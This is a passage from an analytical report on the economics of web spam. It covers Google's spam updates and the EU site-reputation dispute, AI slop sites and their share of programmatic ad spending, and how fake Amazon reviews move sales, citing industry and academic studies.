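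Google describes how its reviewers judge pages that one company places on another's site. They consider whether the page matches the rest of the site in appearance and quality, who takes responsibility for it, and whether the same text appears elsewhere. No single factor is decisive. In one of Google's examples, a business publication hosts an article with links to a marketplace for CBD oils. The article has no named author, no menu leads to it, and its text duplicates the marketplace's own, so Google would probably act against it. A coupon section run with an outside partner would probably be acceptable if readers can reach it from the home page and the publisher takes editorial responsibility. Reviewers are judging how much control the host has over the page, which is easier to establish than the host's motive.

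Such traces will sometimes mislead. If software wrongly classified one honest page in a thousand as spam, it would misjudge 100 million of every 100 billion honest pages in the index. The mistakes would also tend to fall on the same kinds of sites, such as the bus-stop site, which has the templates and page count of a spam site. Spammers can imitate signs of quality once they know or guess them, so Google has a reason to keep its tests secret. That secrecy makes wrongful penalties harder for site owners to contest.

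### Enforcement from 2024 to 2026

Google's current rules date from 5 March 2024, when it published *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024). The post introduced policies on scaled content abuse, expired domain abuse and site reputation abuse, which is Google's name for parasite SEO. At the same time, Google released a core update, which revises how it ranks pages in general, and a spam update, which improves the systems that detect violations.

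Google ran four spam updates between March and October 2026. The first took less than a day, from 24 to 25 March, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google March 2026 Spam Update Unleashed (& Finished)* (2026). The second came in late June, and the third ran from 18 to 21 August. The fourth began on 24 September (Schwartz, *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out*, 2026) and ended on 8 October.

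This pace matters to the spammer who needs seven months to recover the cost of 100,000 pages. The August 2025 spam update was the first since December 2024, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2025), so spammers had about eight months to make a profit. After March 2026, the gaps between updates were roughly three months, two months and five weeks. The comparison is only rough, because Google's systems also work between updates and no update catches every spam site. But frequent updates can make spam unprofitable even if each one comes after the pages start to rank.

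Google has revealed little about what these updates did. It called the March update "a normal spam update" for all languages and locations, and would not tell Search Engine Roundtable what share of searches it affected. Google did publish that figure in 2011 for its change against low-quality sites. For the August update, Google's status page gives only the dates and the global scope. John Mueller, who works on search at Google, said the company names updates mainly for transparency and separately publishes anything site owners need to act on, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Announces Search Updates For Transparency, Actionable Updates Get Blog Posts*.

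Accounts of which sites an update targeted are therefore mostly inferences by consultants, who look at the sites that lost traffic and try to work out why. GSQi examined four such sites after the August update:

- A site on a sensitive subject, where bad advice can do serious harm, had built pages for many countries from templates and machine-written text. It disappeared from the results for more than 200,000 queries.
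- A shopping site had copied its categories and products from Amazon to earn commissions, with machine-written text at the bottom of its pages. It disappeared for more than 14,000.
- The product-information site with 1.5 million pages dropped across all its sections.
- A site with over 250,000 pages sent visitors who clicked its main links to a riskier site. It lost or dropped in rankings for almost 25,000 queries.

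All four sites had mass-produced pages, but GSQi reports machine-written text on only the first two. This fits Google's claim that its rule does not depend on the use of AI. The evidence is weak, though, because GSQi chose sites that had already dropped and did not compare them with similar sites that kept their rankings. Many sites built from templates may not have dropped in August.

In *The Panda-Style Update Happened*, a consultant's analysis from December, Taylor (2026) makes a similar inference about the November 2026 core update. Taylor thinks the update hit sections of sites built from templates, and likens it to Panda, the 2011 change that hurt content farms. Google called it only a core update, so it could have had other aims.

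### Spam rules for AI answers

On 15 May 2026 Google stated that its spam policies also apply to AI-generated answers in its search engine. Gizmodo's *Google’s Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI* reported that these answers include AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with ordinary results, and AI Mode, which answers questions in a conversation. Google called this a clarification, which implies that it thought the rules already covered such answers.

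The new wording matters because AI search gives spammers more queries to target. Google's system may run several related searches, known as fan-out queries, to answer one question. A publisher might try to guess all of these queries and make a page for each. Google's guide for site owners warns that doing this mainly to manipulate rankings or AI answers is scaled content abuse. For example, a shop that publishes 200 versions of its returns policy is probably trying to influence the system, since one clear page would help both customers and the AI system.

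GSQi observes that a site hit by a spam update can also drop out of Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google cannot enforce its rules on other companies' chatbots, but those that find sources through Google may no longer find the penalized site either.

### The European dispute over site reputation

Google's policy on third-party pages led to a dispute with the European Commission, the EU's executive body. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*, Google widened the policy in November 2024 and began enforcing it in Europe in January 2025. Publishers objected that it punished them for an ordinary source of income. Newspapers have long run sponsored articles and shopping guides with commercial partners, and a manual action could remove a whole section from search results almost overnight.

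On 13 November 2025 the European Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that places special duties on the largest online platforms. It is examining whether Google gave publishers fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions, under provisions that JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) identifies as Articles 6(5) and 6(12). The Commission had seen signs that Google was demoting news sites for carrying partners' content. The Star's *Google hit with EU antitrust investigation into its spam policy* (2025) reports that the Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, expressed concern about this. Google replied that it needed its anti-spam policy to fight parasite SEO.

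A breach of the law can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. By 6 May 2026 Google had offered changes to settle the case, according to The Next Web's *Google offers EU concessions on news-search ranking* (2026). Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced the outcome on 28 August. Since 30 August, manual actions under this policy have not affected search results for people in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein), though they still apply elsewhere. In the EEA, Google may instead treat the section as separate from its host site, so that over time it ranks on its own merits.

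A casino page that would rank fortieth on its own site might rank fifth because a newspaper hosts it. A manual action could push the page below fortieth place or remove it from the results. Separation would let it fall gradually towards fortieth as it lost the benefit of the newspaper's reputation. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, points out that the two may eventually have much the same effect. But separation is slower, because under Google's policy it is not automatic and a separated section does not lose the main site's ranking signals at once, so a spammer in Europe may have longer to profit.

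Each side's supporters have exaggerated what happened. A Commission spokesman welcomed "the repeal of this policy" in Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine*, but Google still reviews hosted pages in Europe and can still separate them. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Won't Enforce Its Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions In Europe* (2026) attributed the change to a Commission mandate, but the Commission had not ruled that Google broke the law. The possible fine did give Google a strong reason to agree. Google says it changed its enforcement after discussions with the Commission, and it continues to defend the policy.

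The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argues in *Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026) that the change could make European results less useful and more open to spam. It published this prediction four days after the change took effect. Researchers should now be able to test it by running the same English queries in Dublin, which is in the EEA, and London, which isn't, and comparing how many hosted casino and coupon pages appear.

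### How much machine-written text ranks

Low-quality pages were a problem in product searches before AI text was common. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) tracked 7,392 product-review queries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. It found that only a small share of product reviews on the web used affiliate links, but most of those in the search results did. Pages with more affiliate marketing tended to have simpler text. The search engines' updates reduced spam, but mostly for a short time. The data predate the March 2024 policies and do not show who or what wrote the pages, so the study is more useful as a baseline than as a description of search today.

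Graphite, the marketing agency behind the count of new articles, has also measured how much AI-generated text appears in top Google results. Its *AI Content & Search*, which appears to be its May 2024 study, examined the articles and lists among the top 20 results for 2,200 search terms. About 12% of these pages were more than half AI-generated, including about 3% that were purely AI-generated, meaning that the detector attributed at least 90% of the text to AI. In commerce, 8% were purely AI-generated.

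Graphite discarded about 40% of the pages it tested because the detector gave uncertain results for too much of their text. These probably included AI drafts that people had reworked, so the study provides little evidence about the mixed text that many businesses publish. Graphite also left out product and category pages. The 8% figure for commerce therefore covers articles such as buying guides, and the figure for shops' own listings could be quite different.

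Graphite's later and larger study, *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, used 31,493 search terms and results from June 2025. It found that 14% of the ranking articles were mainly AI-generated. This should be compared with the earlier 12%, because the 3% counts only pages that were almost entirely AI-generated. Graphite had changed detectors, so the rise from 12% to 14% may not be real. It reports a false positive rate of 4.2% and a miss rate of 0.6% for the new detector. Applying the correction formula with these rates reduces the 14% to about 10%.

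Machine-written articles were also rarer near the top, making up 7% of the articles in first place, or about 3% after the same correction. In a second test, Graphite picked one AI-generated and one human-written page at random for each search term that had both. The human-written pages ranked higher on average, and the difference was far too consistent to be chance.

Graphite's figures do not show whether Google filters out most AI text, because Graphite does not report the ages of the ranked articles. About half of new articles are machine-written, compared with 14% of ranked articles, but the ranked articles include old ones, and nearly all articles from before ChatGPT are human-written. If 30% of the ranked articles were recent and Google treated both kinds alike, about 15% of the ranked articles would be machine-written, close to what Graphite found. If 80% were recent, equal treatment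 would give 40%, and 14% would be evidence of a strong demotion.

Age could also explain some of the difference in rank, since older pages are mostly human-written and have had more time to gather links. The standing of sites matters too, since Visokay and colleagues found more machine-written text on poorly connected sites, which would rank lower whoever wrote their pages. A fair test would compare human-written and machine-written articles of the same age and subject, on sites of similar standing. Graphite's results show that machine-written articles are a minority of what searchers see, but not how much of this is due to Google's action against low-value pages.

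Spammers can make money even if their pages have a low average rank. The first site in GSQi's study had appeared in the results for more than 200,000 queries before the August update removed it. At two cents a page, a spammer can afford for most pages to fail if the few visitors who arrive bring in enough money before Google notices.

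## How spam pages earn money from advertising auctions

A spammer whose site gets visitors can sell advertising without persuading any company to appear on it. Software sells the ad space in an auction while the page loads, and the advertiser's staff never look at the page.

### One ad sale from start to finish

Suppose someone opens a page about pruning roses that has a space for an ad. Code on the page alerts a selling platform, a company that auctions ad space on behalf of sites. The platform sends out a bid request, a short message containing the site's address, the size of the space and details about the visitor, such as location and device type. Buying platforms, which act for advertisers, check the request against each advertiser's instructions and return bids. The highest bid wins and the ad appears, usually in well under a second. The industry quotes prices as CPM, the price of a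 thousand ad impressions, so a kettle maker that wins with a bid of $4 pays 0.4 cents for this ad.

The platforms then take their fees. The Association of National Advertisers, an American trade body, tracks its members' automated ad purchases in its *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2025). In the third quarter of 2025, about 14% of their spending on websites and mobile apps went to buying platforms and data, and another 13% went to selling platforms. The remaining 73% reached the websites and apps. At that rate, the site in this example gets about 0.29 cents.

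Advertisers choose their audience, maximum price and any sites to avoid before the auction. Software then bids based on the address and a few labels in the bid request, without anyone at the advertiser seeing the page. Checking afterwards is also hard. The median advertiser in ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) had ads on about 26,000 sites and apps in one quarter, too many for anyone to read. The platforms hold the records of where each ad ran, and some advertisers struggle to get them. According to the benchmark, 86 advertisers had asked for these records by early 2026, and 66 had received them with permission to share them.

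### Made-for-advertising sites, ad fraud and AI slop

A made-for-advertising site shows its visitors as many ads as possible. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining made-for-advertising*, lists the usual features: dense ads, ads that refresh automatically, slideshows and templated content. Operators often buy visitors cheaply, usually with clickbait ads on other sites, and resell the visitors' attention at a higher price, a practice known as arbitrage.

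Made-for-advertising sites differ from ad fraud with fake visitors, where a program loads the page and no person sees the ad. Their visitors are real, so the advertiser gets the impression it paid for, though the visitor was probably trying to reach the next page. The term AI slop describes a page's content, so a slideshow written by freelancers can be made for advertising without being slop. A machine-written recipe site with two ads a page and visitors from Google can be slop even though it isn't made for advertising.

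One operator can move between these businesses. Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* describes a group of sites that DoubleVerify, which checks ad placements for advertisers, had flagged for drawing mostly bots. DoubleVerify noticed the group when real people suddenly started to visit.

### What it takes to make a profit

The operator's profit on an article is:

profit = visits × (ads seen per visit × site's CPM / 1,000 − cost of attracting a visit) − production cost

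Here the site's CPM is what it receives, after fees, for every thousand ad views. A page with five ads and a CPM of $1 would earn half a cent per visit, as in the earlier examples.

AutoBait, a network that DoubleVerify exposed and named in March 2026, provides real values for some of these terms. Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026), in *DV Exclusive*, describe more than 200 sites that looked like independent lifestyle blogs but carried the same machine-written articles and images. The operators left their prompts readable in the sites' code. The article prompt specifies a set number of slides with short, literal headlines, such as "A mole with a funny shape", and places the most shocking slides first. Readers who might have left after one slide then stay for several and see more ads per visit.

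Some AutoBait articles had 56 slides, each with room for eight ads, so a reader who saw every slide would see 448 ads. A slide cost 4 cents to generate, apparently mostly for the picture, so the longest articles cost just under $2.25. At an assumed price of $1 per thousand impressions, one full reading earns the site about 45 cents, and the article repays its cost after about 2,250 impressions, or five full readings. Shorter articles also need five, because each slide costs 4 cents and earns 0.8 cents per reader. The ads also refreshed every few seconds, so a slow reader would bring in more revenue.

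The $1 CPM may be too low or too high. ANA's advertisers paid an average of $3.58 in open auctions in early 2026, but sites like these probably get less than average and leave some ad spaces unsold.

Five readings are enough only if the readers cost nothing. Some of AutoBait's may have, since many of its domains had belonged to legitimate sites whose owners let them lapse, according to Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation*. One had belonged to a financial blogger who died. Operators who buy their visitors have a different budget. Suppose each visit costs 5 cents, and the average visitor leaves after ten slides, having seen 80 ads worth 8 cents. With 10,000 visits, the profit is:

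10,000 × (80 × $1 / 1,000 − $0.05) − $2.24 = $297.76

The visits cost $500, over 200 times as much as the article. If the article were free, the profit would rise by less than 1%. If each visit cost 8 cents, the operator would lose money even with a free article.

Cheap generation still helps because operators can afford articles that fail. An operator who cannot predict which articles people will click on can make a hundred for $224, test them all, and buy more visits only for the few that are profitable.

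AI can also reduce the cost of attracting visitors. Digiday describes ads in which AI-generated women offer virtual companionship, but clicking on one leads to paid search results and pages crowded with other ads. DoubleVerify says operators can replace the companionship ads within hours with new ones that look completely different, so the same person may fall for them again. DoubleVerify counted over 2 million visits a month to such networks in early 2026 and estimated that one network could earn in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Rocky Moss, who runs the rival data company DeepSee, had been tracking similar pages but had not yet seen brands' ads on them.

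These sums are modest for a global industry, and AutoBait probably involved a modest sum too. DoubleVerify counted tens of millions of impressions, and even 90 million at $3.58 per thousand would come to only about $320,000, although a PPC Land headline put the cost to advertisers in the millions. DoubleVerify has a reason to make such schemes look alarming, since it sells a filter against them and advertises it in its post about AutoBait.

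### How much advertising money AI slop receives

The best estimate is that AI slop took between 1.3% and 2.4% of automated ad spending on the open web, which excludes social networks and search engines, from January to March 2026. It comes from a July 2026 study by the Trustworthy Accountability Group, an industry body that fights ad fraud, with ANA and the technology company Fiducia (TAG, 2026).

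The study classified content by its quality as well as its origin. It excluded automatically written sports scores, articles that a person had edited and added a perspective to, and sites that were open about collecting AI content. It therefore comes closer to measuring AI spam than the detector-based counts of web pages do, although it measures money rather than pages.

The two ends of the range come from separate methods:

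- DeepSee classified whole domains, covering $33.97 million of spending. It put the slop share at 2.4%.
- Mobian, which analyses the content of pages for advertisers, examined pages as they appeared to a visitor. Its data covered 233 million web addresses, 4.45 billion impressions and $14.84 million of spending. It made more than 30,000 page evaluations, and people checked the flags. It put the share at 1.3%, with a 99% confidence interval of 0.98% to 1.56%.

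Fernandez (2026) points out in *AI slop takes up to 2.4% of programmatic spend* that the interval applies only to the 1.3% figure. The higher figure has no stated margin of error. It may be higher because labeling a domain also counts its decent pages, or because human checks removed false flags from the lower figure. Fernandez also notes that DeepSee, Mobian and Fiducia all sell services related to the problem they measured.

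The share of ad spending that went to slop varied widely, from 0.11% for one advertiser to 13.84% for another. On a budget of $1 million, those shares would be $1,100 and $138,400. Much of this variation probably depends on where a company buys ads. Known publishers had almost no slop, but it made up 3.7% of impressions on unknown domains and 4% to 8% on some small exchanges.

The study identified 11,552 slop domains, covering typical content-farm subjects such as parenting, recipes and hairstyles. If these are the domains behind the 2.4%, they shared about $815,000 over three months, or roughly $70 each, before fees. Other advertisers paid them too, so their total income was higher. Even so, if each site earned close to $70, an operator would need many of them to make much money, which fits a network like AutoBait.

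### Why slop passes quality checks

By the usual measures, slop was slightly better than the clean pages in the study. Invalid traffic, meaning visits from bots and other illegitimate sources, was 0.05% on slop and 0.32% on clean pages. Viewability, the share of ads that a visitor could see, was 77.2% on slop and 74.9% on clean pages. A web ad usually counts as viewable if at least half of it is on screen for one second. After allowing for ads that could not be measured, slop met the study's premium grade more than 70% of the time.

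The industry designed these tests to catch bots and hidden ads, and sites like AutoBait's have neither. A real person looks at a slide surrounded by ads, whereas many ads in a long newspaper article sit further down than most readers scroll. PPC Land adds that slop sites must pass verification to get paid, so their builders avoid bot traffic and make pages that load quickly. An advertiser that sets its software to favour viewable ads may therefore end up favouring slop sites.

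Slop also cost advertisers more, at $7.08 per thousand quality impressions against $6.15 for clean pages. Unlike an ordinary CPM, this price divides ad spending by only the impressions that met the quality tests, so it rises when more ads fail. Slop did better on fraud and viewability, so its higher price probably reflects higher bids. But ANA's standard definition of a quality impression excludes made-for-advertising sites, and the study put 88% of slop in that class. If the study kept that exclusion, the $7.08 applies only to the other 12%.

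Viewability and invalid traffic differ so little between slop and other pages that tests of them mostly fail to tell the two apart. Page design is a better signal, since templated sites made up 30.0% of slop and 1.2% of clean inventory. Blocking every templated site would still be a mistake. If slop is 2.4% of spending and those rates apply to spending, each $1,000 includes about $7 on templated slop and $12 on clean templated sites, such as the site with a page for every bus stop. The filter would miss most slop, and most of the spending it blocked would be on honest publishers.

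### How slop can be a large part of a small class

TAG describes slop's share of ad spending as comparable to the 1.1% that ANA found going to made-for-advertising sites in the same quarter. But if 88% of slop is on such sites, that slop alone should account for between 1.1% and 2.1% of spending. The lower figure would mean that nearly every made-for-advertising site is slop, and the upper figure is more than ANA found for the whole class.

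The most likely explanation is that the percentages are shares of different totals. ANA's 1.1% is a share of all the spending it tracked, of which 47.5% went to internet-connected television and 42.3% to websites. Television has almost no made-for-advertising content. If all the made-for-advertising spending was on websites, it made up about 2.6% of website spending, which is enough to include the slop. ANA also subtracts losses in sequence, so its 1.1% may omit made-for-advertising impressions that had already failed the viewability test.

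The 88% may use yet another base. TAG calls it a share of slop "inventory", but PPC Land describes it as a share of the 11,552 domains. A share of domains could differ a lot from a share of money. DeepSee classified the domains in the slop study and has also supplied ANA's made-for-advertising data, so part of the overlap may reflect how one company defines its categories.

### The fall since 2023 and the rise in early 2026

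Slop's share looks small beside the share of spending that went to made-for-advertising sites a few years ago. A 2023 ANA study of $123 million in open-web spending by 21 advertisers found that about 15% went to such sites. By the second quarter of 2025, the median advertiser in ANA's benchmark spent 0.8% on them, down from 2.3% a quarter earlier, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*.

In the third quarter of 2025, the median share of advertisers' spending that went to made-for-advertising sites was down to about 0.4%, but a quarter of advertisers still spent between 3.3% and 27.4% of their web budgets on these sites. Television does not explain the fall, because the overall share that quarter was still only 0.7% with television excluded.

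Advertisers also moved money into private marketplaces, where only invited sites can sell, and these took nearly 88% of automated spending by mid-2025, according to ANA (2025). By the third quarter, the share was only 1.40% even in open auctions, compared with 0.41% in private ones, so this shift cannot explain most of the fall. Most of it must have come from advertisers and platforms blocking the sites, or from the companies in the benchmark being more careful than those in the 2023 study.

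The share rose to 1.1% in the first quarter of 2026, after staying between 0.4% and 0.6% throughout 2025. ANA (2026) calls AI slop an emerging type of made-for-advertising content that needs attention. Slop may well have caused the rise, but the number of participating advertisers also grew from 54 to 86 that quarter, and the new ones may have had weaker controls. ANA could separate the two explanations by publishing the change for advertisers that took part in both quarters.

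Flynn and Fischer (2026) report in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* that monthly ad requests to AI slop pages rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. An ad request is only an offer to sell ad space, so the increase doesn't mean that advertisers spent over four times as much.

Made-for-advertising sites may take a much larger share of spending across the whole market than they do in ANA's sample. Pixalate (2025) estimated that they took 10% of global open-web ad spending, or about $716 million, in the second quarter of 2025, when ANA's median was 0.8%. Pixalate sells protection against ad fraud and uses its own list of sites, which may be broader. But ANA's sample consists of advertisers that volunteered for a programme on reducing waste, so it probably understates the losses of less careful companies.

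### Counting the content farms

NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had identified 3,006 AI content farms by March 2026. The number had more than doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 a month. NewsGuard counts a site if it has a substantial amount of machine-written content, doesn't clearly disclose this, and looks to an average reader like the work of human journalists. The company finds candidates with Pangram's detector, and its analysts then remove false positives.

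One of these sites, News 24, published a false story that Coca-Cola had threatened to withdraw its Super Bowl sponsorship. Coca-Cola does not sponsor the Super Bowl. Ads for Expedia, AT&T and other large brands appeared beside the story, though those companies may not have known the site existed.

NewsGuard links 358 of the farms on the list, about 12%, to a pro-Russian influence operation. Those farms do not exist to make money, so cutting off advertising would probably do little to stop them.

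DeepSee's block list is far longer than NewsGuard's. According to Digiday, DeepSee classed 221,194 domains as AI slop in 2026, up from 96,791 in May 2025. It lists sites on any subject, while NewsGuard counts only news and information sites and has people confirm each one. Both companies sell their lists to advertisers and have an interest in making them long. Better detection may also explain part of the growth, particularly at NewsGuard, which announced its latest count along with a new detection system. The lists are more useful for avoiding these sites than for estimating how many exist.

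### How advertisers can defend themselves

Slop is a small part of what a typical advertiser wastes, which weakens the incentive to fight it. In early 2026, ANA's advertisers lost 1.1% of their spending to made-for-advertising sites, compared with 13.3% to ads that nobody could see and 25.9% to fees. The share of spending that bought quality impressions rose from 43.3% to a record 45.1% in the second quarter (ANA, 2026), so advertisers had little reason to worry about slop if they looked only at this headline measure.

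Seller declarations are the most basic defence. A site publishes a file that names the companies allowed to sell its ad space, and selling platforms publish lists of the sites they represent. A buying platform can compare the two and reject a seller that falsely claims to offer space on a newspaper's site. But AutoBait's operators could fill in such a file truthfully, since the declarations only show who is selling the space, not whether the page is worth reading.

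An inclusion list limits an advertiser to sites it has approved. In ANA's data for the third quarter of 2025, made-for-advertising sites received none of the spending on the 100 largest sites and apps, but 5.61% of the spending outside the top 3,000. The top 3,000 already received 94% of all spending, so a list of that length would barely change where most ads appear. Most of the lost revenue would come from honest small publishers, because about 94% of spending outside the top 3,000 went to sites that were not made for advertising. A private marketplace is a looser version of the same idea, and some made-for-advertising sites still get in.

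Moss recommends that advertisers buying space through Google's exchange use only sites that have appeared consistently in auctions for more than a year. This would exclude most throwaway sites, but also any honest site in its first year. DeepSee sells the kind of data needed to apply this rule.

TAG's study also suggests that publishers seek independent certification, such as the Ethical AI Certification from the Alliance for Audited Media (AAM), a body that audits publishers. A day later, AAM's *What Advertisers and Publishers Should Know about the New Study* (2026) used the findings to promote the certificate to publishers. A certificate may reassure advertisers about sites that have one, but the lack of one proves little about a site.

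Pre-bid filters check a site against a block list or a score before the buying platform bids. NewsGuard's list works this way on The Trade Desk, a large buying platform, and DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science sell their own filters. A filter for made-for-advertising sites should already remove most slop, given the 88% overlap. Integral's slop filter covered only English text on the open web when it became generally available in May 2026. Integral, which sells the filter, reports a 49% higher success rate for ads on pages without slop, according to PPC Land. If the figure is right, appearing on slop hurts advertisers' results as well as their reputation.

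Filters also have to be fast, because a blocked operator can open another site. Suppose an operator starts a new site with 1,000 AutoBait-style articles for $2,240, and it gets 10,000 visits a day at the 3-cent margin in the earlier example. The site makes $300 a day and recovers the cost of the articles in about 7.5 days. If the filters catch it on the fifth day, the operator loses about $740. If they take a month, the operator makes a profit of almost $6,800 and can pay for three more sites.

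## How fake reviews move sales, and what AI changes

A spam site earns a fraction of a cent when a visitor sees an ad, while a fake review can help a seller earn the profit on a whole sale. The third premise of the contamination argument is that fake reviews and product listings distort what people buy. The evidence for reviews is good, but much of it predates ChatGPT and concerns reviews that people wrote.

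### Honest or fake, human or machine

Since a review is fake when the experience behind it is missing, whoever or whatever wrote it, there are four cases:

| | A person wrote the text | A machine wrote the text |
|---|---|---|
| Real experience | A customer describes a kettle after a month's use | The same customer has a chatbot turn rough notes into a review |
| No real experience | A paid reviewer praises a kettle still in its box | A seller generates praise for a kettle nobody has tried |

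A text detector can only distinguish machine-written reviews from human-written ones, not fake reviews from genuine ones. Suppose a shop has 900 genuine reviews, 45 of them written with a chatbot, and 100 fake ones, 30 of them machine-written. A detector that identified machine-written text perfectly would flag 75 reviews, including 45 genuine ones, and miss the 70 fakes written by people.

Some review sites draw the line at experience and others at authorship. Amazon and Trustpilot allow customers to use AI if the review reflects what really happened to them, while Yelp requires people to write their own text, according to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*

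A purchase does not prove that a review is genuine, because a paid reviewer may buy a product and never open it. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) uses the term "incentivized review" for one written by a customer who gets a free product, such as a kettle, in return for an honest opinion. That customer gets the product whatever the rating and normally discloses the gift, whereas the buyer of a fake review pays only for five stars.

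### The rating loop

Proserpio, Hollenbeck and He point out in *How Fake Customer Reviews Do — and Don't — Work* (2021) that Amazon and similar shops use ratings to help rank products in their search results. A better rating therefore moves a product up the page, where more people see and buy it. Some of those buyers leave genuine reviews, and more reviews attract more buyers. One researcher told Marketplace in *Can AI product review summaries help us make better purchase decisions* (2023) that shoppers gravitate towards the products with the most reviews, whatever the rating.

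Suppose a kettle has 40 genuine reviews averaging 3.6 stars, and its seller buys 20 fake five-star reviews. If the shop displays a simple average, the new rating is:

(40 × 3.6 + 20 × 5) / 60 = 4.07

The kettle now appears when shoppers filter for four stars and above. Sixteen fake reviews would have been enough for this. A kettle with 400 genuine reviews at the same average would have needed 160, so the rating of a product with few reviews is much cheaper to manipulate.

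The gain does not last if the kettle is mediocre. After ten more genuine reviews averaging 3.6 stars, the rating is back to 4.0, and the next typical review drops the kettle out of the filtered results. To stay at four stars, the seller has to buy two fakes for every five genuine reviews. The extra sales make this harder because they bring in genuine reviews faster. A good but little-known kettle would not have this problem, since its genuine reviews would keep the rating up.

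### The market for fake Amazon reviews

Sherry He and colleagues observed this trade by having research assistants join private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. Between October 2019 and June 2020, they identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were buying reviews. In 2020 they found about 23 such groups on an average day. Each had around 16,000 members, though many people belonged to several groups, and 568 new requests a day.

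The seller gives the reviewer search terms instead of a link, because a link might alert Amazon. The reviewer finds and buys the product, waits about ten days, and posts a long five-star review, preferably with photographs. The seller then refunds the price through PayPal. Only about 15% of the products came with a cash payment on top, which averaged $6.24.

For a $25 product that costs $15 to make, the seller refunds $27.37, including sales tax and the PayPal fee. Amazon passes on $23 of the purchase price after an 8% commission. The seller is therefore down $4.37 plus the $15 product, or $19.37 per review. An ordinary sale earns $8, so the review pays for itself if it brings in 2.4 extra sales. In general, when there is no cash payment:

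extra sales needed = (1 − m + t + f + c) / (m − c)

Here m is the seller's margin before Amazon's commission, t is the sales tax rate, f is the PayPal fee and c is the commission, all as shares of the price. If the $25 product costs $20 to make, the seller needs 8.1 extra sales. So fake reviews are most profitable for products that are cheap to make relative to their price, and some of those products are cheap to make because their quality is poor.

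The products in the study already looked established and well rated when the assistants first saw a request for reviews. Their average rating was 4.4 stars and the median product had 45 reviews, though earlier purchases of fake reviews may have inflated both figures. Only 17 products were in their first week on sale.

After sellers began recruiting reviewers, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled, and the average rating of new reviews rose from about 4.3 to 4.5 stars. Estimated sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week. The rise in ratings faded within two to four weeks, but the products' improved position in search results lasted longer. These figures do not prove that the reviews caused the increase in sales, because the sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising. Some of the extra sales were the reviewers' own purchases.

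In mid-March 2020 Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual, which helped He and colleagues isolate the effect of fake reviews on sales. Sellers who had just started buying reviews got little benefit from them, so their 74 products served as a control group for the 1,307 products whose sellers started at other times. Amazon ranks products by sales, with 1 as the best seller. The control group's rank numbers rose by about 22%, meaning that its sales fell relative to other products, while the other group's rank numbers fell by about 16%. The comparison implies that successful fake reviews lowered a product's rank number by about 31%. Both groups had recruited paid reviewers, so the effect of those reviewers' own purchases should mostly cancel out.

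The control group is small, and its products were older and had more reviews than the rest. He and colleagues matched similar products to reduce this problem. The deletions also coincided with the start of the Covid-19 pandemic in the United States, when shopping habits changed abruptly. The method accounts for changes that affected all products equally, but not for a shock that hit the control products harder.

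When sellers stopped buying reviews, sales fell, ratings ended up lower than before the campaigns, and the share of one-star reviews rose. For products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when sellers began recruiting reviewers, more than 20% of new ratings were one-star two months later. This is evidence against the theory that fake reviews are fairly harmless because good but unknown sellers buy a few to get noticed and then keep their ratings on merit. One-star reviews are an imperfect measure of quality, since a buyer who expected an excellent kettle may judge an average one harshly, though that buyer was still misled.

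Ratings may affect app rankings in a similar way. HKU Business School's *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms* describes a study of 58 million reviews of 40,570 apps in China's App Store from 2018 and 2019. Apple filtered out roughly 10% of the reviews, and the researchers classed 86% of those as manipulated. Fake five-star reviews were associated with significantly better app rankings within a week, but developers who buy reviews may also be promoting their apps in other ways.

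### What AI makes cheaper

None of the $19.37 in the Amazon example pays for writing. The reviewer writes the review as part of the deal, and most sellers offer only a refund. AI-written text therefore barely changes the cost of a fake review that requires a purchase. It matters much more for a free app or a plumber's map listing, where the reviewer doesn't have to buy anything. If a spammer pays 50 cents for an account and $2 for a freelancer to write the review, replacing the freelancer with a language model cuts the cost by about 80%.

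AI also makes it easier to vary the wording, so spammers no longer have to post near-copies of one review. A model can review the same kettle in the voice of a tired parent, a student or a retired engineer. Spammers also don't need to know the shoppers' language. He et al. note that Amazon's fraud detection is more likely to filter out reviews written by cheap foreign workers with limited English, but a language model can write fluent English for them.

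Much of the evidence of fraud lies outside the text, and most of it remains when AI writes the review. Each review still needs an account and, on Amazon, usually a purchase. Sellers in the Facebook groups accepted only people in the United States who had already reviewed other products. Twenty five-star reviews in three days also look suspicious however well they are written, which is one reason sellers ask reviewers to wait.

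AI helps spammers build up an account's history. Max Spero, who runs Pangram, told ABC News that many AI-written reviews on Yelp seemed to come from people trying to earn the site's "Elite" badge, which marks trusted reviewers. The badge makes an account's later reviews more convincing, including any paid ones.

### Whether people can tell

*Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 288 adults in the United Kingdom judged whether 50 product reviews were real or fake. They were right 50.82% of the time, about the same as chance. The researchers took 25 reviews of home and kitchen products from Amazon and generated 25 more with OpenAI's o1 model, using a prompt that asked for typing errors, slang, uneven lengths and a realistic spread of star ratings. Participants saw each review with information about the product.

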